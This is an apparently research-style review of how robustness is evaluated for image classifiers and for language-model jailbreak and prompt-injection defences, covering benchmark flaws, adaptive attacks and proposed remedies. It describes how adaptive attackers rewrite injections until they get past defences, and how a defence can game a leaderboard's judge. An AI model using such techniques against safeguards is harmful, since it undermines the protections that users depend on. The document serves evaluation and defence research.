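Each component seemed to improve its base model under AutoAttack but ended up scoring below it. If we treat the scores as separate samples of 10,000 images, only the neural ODE case has both an initial gain and a final deficit larger than noise. In the MeanSparse cases, at least one of these gaps could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that MeanSparse has no demonstrated benefit.

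MeanSparse removes small variations around the average value of a network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) cited the RobustBench rankings as evidence of record robust accuracy. The later attacks used a smooth approximation to compute gradients, the same technique that had defeated thermometer encoding in 2018. The leaderboard shows no reliability warning for either CIFAR-10 entry, so a developer can't take the absence of a warning as evidence that a reported accuracy is reliable.

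These counts probably understate the errors, because an uncorrected score may mean that nobody tried a better attack. Researchers have the most reason to attack the top-ranked defences, so errors lower down are more likely to be missed. The entry rules also exclude many of the defences whose scores would fall furthest, so the correction rate of 20 in 137 does not apply to defences in general.

### What language model benchmarks change

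*JailbreakBench* (2024) accepts any jailbreak attack and any defence, and compares them with the same metrics. It also archives the prompts that worked, so other researchers can reproduce a result exactly. But the archived prompts are not adapted to later defences, and developers can train on them.

Prompt injection benchmarks have had a similar problem. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier ones, including AgentDojo, and classifies them all as static. Its platform adapts its attacks to each defence. An attacking model first rewrites an injection using ten strategies. If none works, it makes the text subtler when the defence detected it and more forceful when the target model ignored it.

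Replacing static attacks with an adaptive attacker removes the fixed text, but developers can also learn to beat the attacker's fixed procedure. Geng and colleagues used an attacking model with 4 billion parameters. Tests with a similarly small attacker greatly understated MetaSecAlign's weakness. A leaderboard with a weak adaptive attacker could therefore reward the same mistakes as one with static attacks, while looking more rigorous.

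Open competitions bring in people who can change tactics completely. They also share the deadline problem of the NeurIPS contests, because participants stop when the prizes are gone. Participants also choose which defences to attack, so a defence may survive because few people attacked it. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues could not produce a ranking. To produce one, organisers would have to assign participants to defences at random, with the same tasks and the same time for each.

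### Remedies and their costs

#### Curves instead of one score

Classifiers can change rank as the perturbation limit changes, so it helps to plot each method's performance against attack strength. MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 settings per model. Its site ranks the classifiers separately by average and worst-case performance.

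For language models, the curve can plot attack success against the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. A buyer who expected many attempts could not have calculated the risk from the one-attempt score, and two products with the same one-attempt score could differ greatly after 100.

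#### Attacks made for each defence

Generating attacks separately for each defence finds weaknesses that a shared list misses. But each defence then faces different attacks, so the evaluator has to put equal effort into attacking each one instead of using the same inputs. A defence tested this year may also look weaker than one tested last year only because its attacker was better.

#### Hidden or refreshed attacks

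Developers can't train on attacks they have never seen, but they can still learn from repeated scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions, each with a true ASR of 20%, to a hidden test of 200 cases. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 15% by luck alone. Limiting submissions reduces this effect. Outsiders can't check whether a hidden attack is strong or fair to all defences, so users have to trust the organiser.

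Replacing the attacks solves the problem of old ones leaking, but scores from before and after the change can't be compared unless the organiser retests the old methods. Retesting requires stored checkpoints and a lot of computation. At the speed that Beyer and colleagues reported for their six jailbreak attacks, retesting 33 models on 300 requests each would take about 200 days on one GPU. Closed products are even harder to retest because the old version may no longer exist.

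#### Rank intervals

Reporting an interval for each rank would stop readers from treating tiny score gaps as real. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the entry in 47th place is within sampling noise of about 20 others, if we treat the scores as independent. A paired test on the same images would distinguish more of these entries. Developers may dislike rank intervals because they often leave no clear winner.

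Confidence intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of test cases. The neural ODE entry lost 7 points because AutoAttack missed failures, and no interval based on AutoAttack's results would have accounted for those failures.

#### Expiry dates

A leaderboard could withdraw a score after a year, or as soon as a better attack appeared, unless someone repeated the test. This would stop readers from treating an old result as current evidence. But it would also penalise small teams that can't afford to retest, and it would remove the long record that shows whether a field is progressing.

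Croce and colleagues promised in 2020 to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it with similar compute. Six years later, the leaderboard still used it. That has kept scores comparable but has also given developers six years to fit their methods to it. A reasonable compromise is to show two scores, one from the fixed attack to track progress over time and one from the strongest known attack to rank the methods. For language models, the second score would need a guaranteed amount of adaptive testing for every entry, because volunteers won't attack them all equally.

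### Why weak tests survive publication

Most new defences have been tested only in the paper that introduces them, using a test their developers designed. A stronger attack takes more work and can only make the headline number worse. A weak attack is hard to spot, because a low attack success rate (ASR) can mean either that the defence is robust or that the attack is bad.

A reviewer learns little from a low attack success rate (ASR) without knowing how strong the attack was. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new defences are truly robust and that these score close to zero on any test. If a weak attack fails against 80% of the non-robust defences, a defence with a near-zero ASR has a 12% chance of being robust. If a strong attack fails against only 5% of them, the chance is 69%. The reviewer therefore has to judge the attack, which may take as much expertise as breaking the defence.

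The best count of adaptive testing comes from a neighbouring field. For *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) read 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later triggers. About 58% of the defences considered an adaptive attacker, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The researchers write in their introduction that such tests almost never happen, which conflicts with their own count. A paper can also consider an adaptive attacker without testing its defence well, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for image classifiers.

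A comparable count for jailbreak and prompt injection defences is hard to find. Google's Gemini team wrote in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that many academic evaluations rely on non-adaptive attacks. There is more precise evidence on whether papers disclose their flaws. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) checked papers on language models and security for methodological pitfalls and found at least one, fully or partly present, in every paper. Those papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were at least likely to be present. The pitfalls cover much more than weak attacks, but the result suggests that readers can't rely on a paper to disclose its own flaws.

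### Whether outside tests became rarer

Independent researchers showed that many early defences for image models could be broken. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks bypassed. They argued in February 2025 that defences for language models were unlikely to get the same scrutiny, because running the models is expensive, automated attacks are inefficient, and adapting an attack takes a lot of human work. Many researchers would therefore lack the resources or the incentive to test other people's defences.

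Outside tests kept appearing. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) appeared the following month and broke all eight defences it tested. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences that October. In 2026, Geng and colleagues retested eight, He and colleagues retested seven, and *AutoDojo* retested ten.

However, these totals overlap heavily. PromptGuard and PIGuard, two filters that anyone can download, appear in each of the last four studies. A few convenient defences are retested often, so the totals don't show that most defences get an outside test.

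Language models have removed much of the human work by writing the attacks. Deep and colleagues built an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Schwinn and colleagues had earlier noted, in a list of objections to their own position, that many attacks already used language models and might improve along with them.

Their point about resources is still reasonable. The most damaging of these studies involved researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as a prize competition. Smaller teams often run small-scale attacks, and failing to break a defence this way is little evidence that the defence is robust.

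Many retesters also have their own defences to promote, an incentive the forecast left out. He et al. introduced RETA in the same paper, one of the eight defences in *PIArena* comes from earlier work led by Geng, and some of *AutoDojo*'s researchers helped develop DRIFT and ROPE. Rivalry produces more tests but gives researchers a reason to attack other people's defences harder than their own. Equal budgets and outside replication therefore matter even when a paper's main subject is evaluation.

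### Whether evaluation became harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreaks are harder to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal and a limit on how much it can change the image. A jailbreak has neither, so researchers disagree about what counts as a success and can't search all the possible attacks. Companies also update closed models without saying so, which makes it unclear which version a published score refers to.

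One of their warnings applies directly to leaderboards. A defence could use the leaderboard's judge as a filter and block every response that the judge flags as harmful. Its measured attack success rate would be zero, even though harmful responses that the judge misses would still get through. The output filter in Deep and colleagues' tests benefited from a similar overlap with the scoring program.

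The re-evaluations support this argument for jailbreaks, where changing the judge can change the result. They support it less for prompt injection, where success is usually easy to check and the main difficulty is finding a strong enough attack. Better automated attackers help with finding stronger attacks, but they don't resolve disagreements about what counts as harm.

Both position papers recommend studying smaller problems with clear answers. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so they could conclude that an attack that fails to find one is weak. This test resembles the planted-failure test for image classifiers and needs no judge.

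Rando and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that a method can do well on a simplified problem and fail in real use. Simple rewording has defeated leading models in ways that automated attacks had not revealed. They suggest that each paper state whether it aims to find real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding, so that reviewers can apply the right standard. A ranking on the hidden-key problem would then be evidence about attack algorithms but not a suitable basis for choosing a product.

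### Changing how researchers publish defences

Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that lack open code or fall outside established frameworks, which would make papers easier to compare. Applied strictly, though, this would also discourage adaptive attacks, which are written for one defence and are often the ones that expose an inflated score. Reviewers could ask for standard attacks to compare methods and an adaptive attack to test the paper's claim.

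The standard attacks are still needed because a defence built for difficult cases may fail on easy ones. In tests by Abad and colleagues, one backdoor defence let through 93.8% of attacks from BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest methods.

#### Separate attack teams and bounties

A separate team running the attack would not share the developers' reason to stop early. RobustML's experience suggests that volunteers are not enough, so a conference or funder would probably have to pay the team. The team may be tempted to claim a break outside the threat model, so both sides need to agree beforehand on the threat model, the budget and the definition of success.

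A bounty can attract more people than a fixed team has, but if it pays for the first success, nobody has a reason to measure how often the attack works. Such a bounty can show that a defence fails, but comparing two defences requires a success rate for each.

#### Registered evaluations

In a registered evaluation, the researchers would publish their test plan before seeing any results. They could fix the test cases, judge, budget and stopping rule in advance, and promise to report the outcome either way. They would have to leave the attack text open, because an adaptive attacker has to change it.

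This would bring more failed attacks into the record. Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent is one published example. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows a related practice. It attacks jailbreak defences using knowledge of how each one works, and identifies the one it could not attack adaptively within its budget, so readers know which score to trust less.

If the team discovers a better kind of attack halfway through, the registered plan may not allow it. The team could report that attack separately, which would keep the registered comparison fair and still make the new weakness public.

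#### Released code and checkpoints

About 80% of the backdoor papers that Abad and colleagues read provided code, but retesting still takes effort. Their 2,798 completed runs used more than 170 days of computing time, even though they tested image classifiers, which are much smaller than most language models. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to try breaking their own defences by hand and to release them in a form that other people can easily prompt.

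Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies that won't release their model weights give researchers access to an unchanged version of the model for a guaranteed period. The companies would have to keep old and possibly vulnerable systems running, and they could still hide how their safeguards work. But outside teams could at least repeat an attack on the system that produced the published score.

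For open models, releasing the checkpoint should be the first requirement, because it takes developers little effort and most of the other remedies depend on it. RobustBench could correct the MeanSparse and neural ODE scores because other people could attack those exact models.
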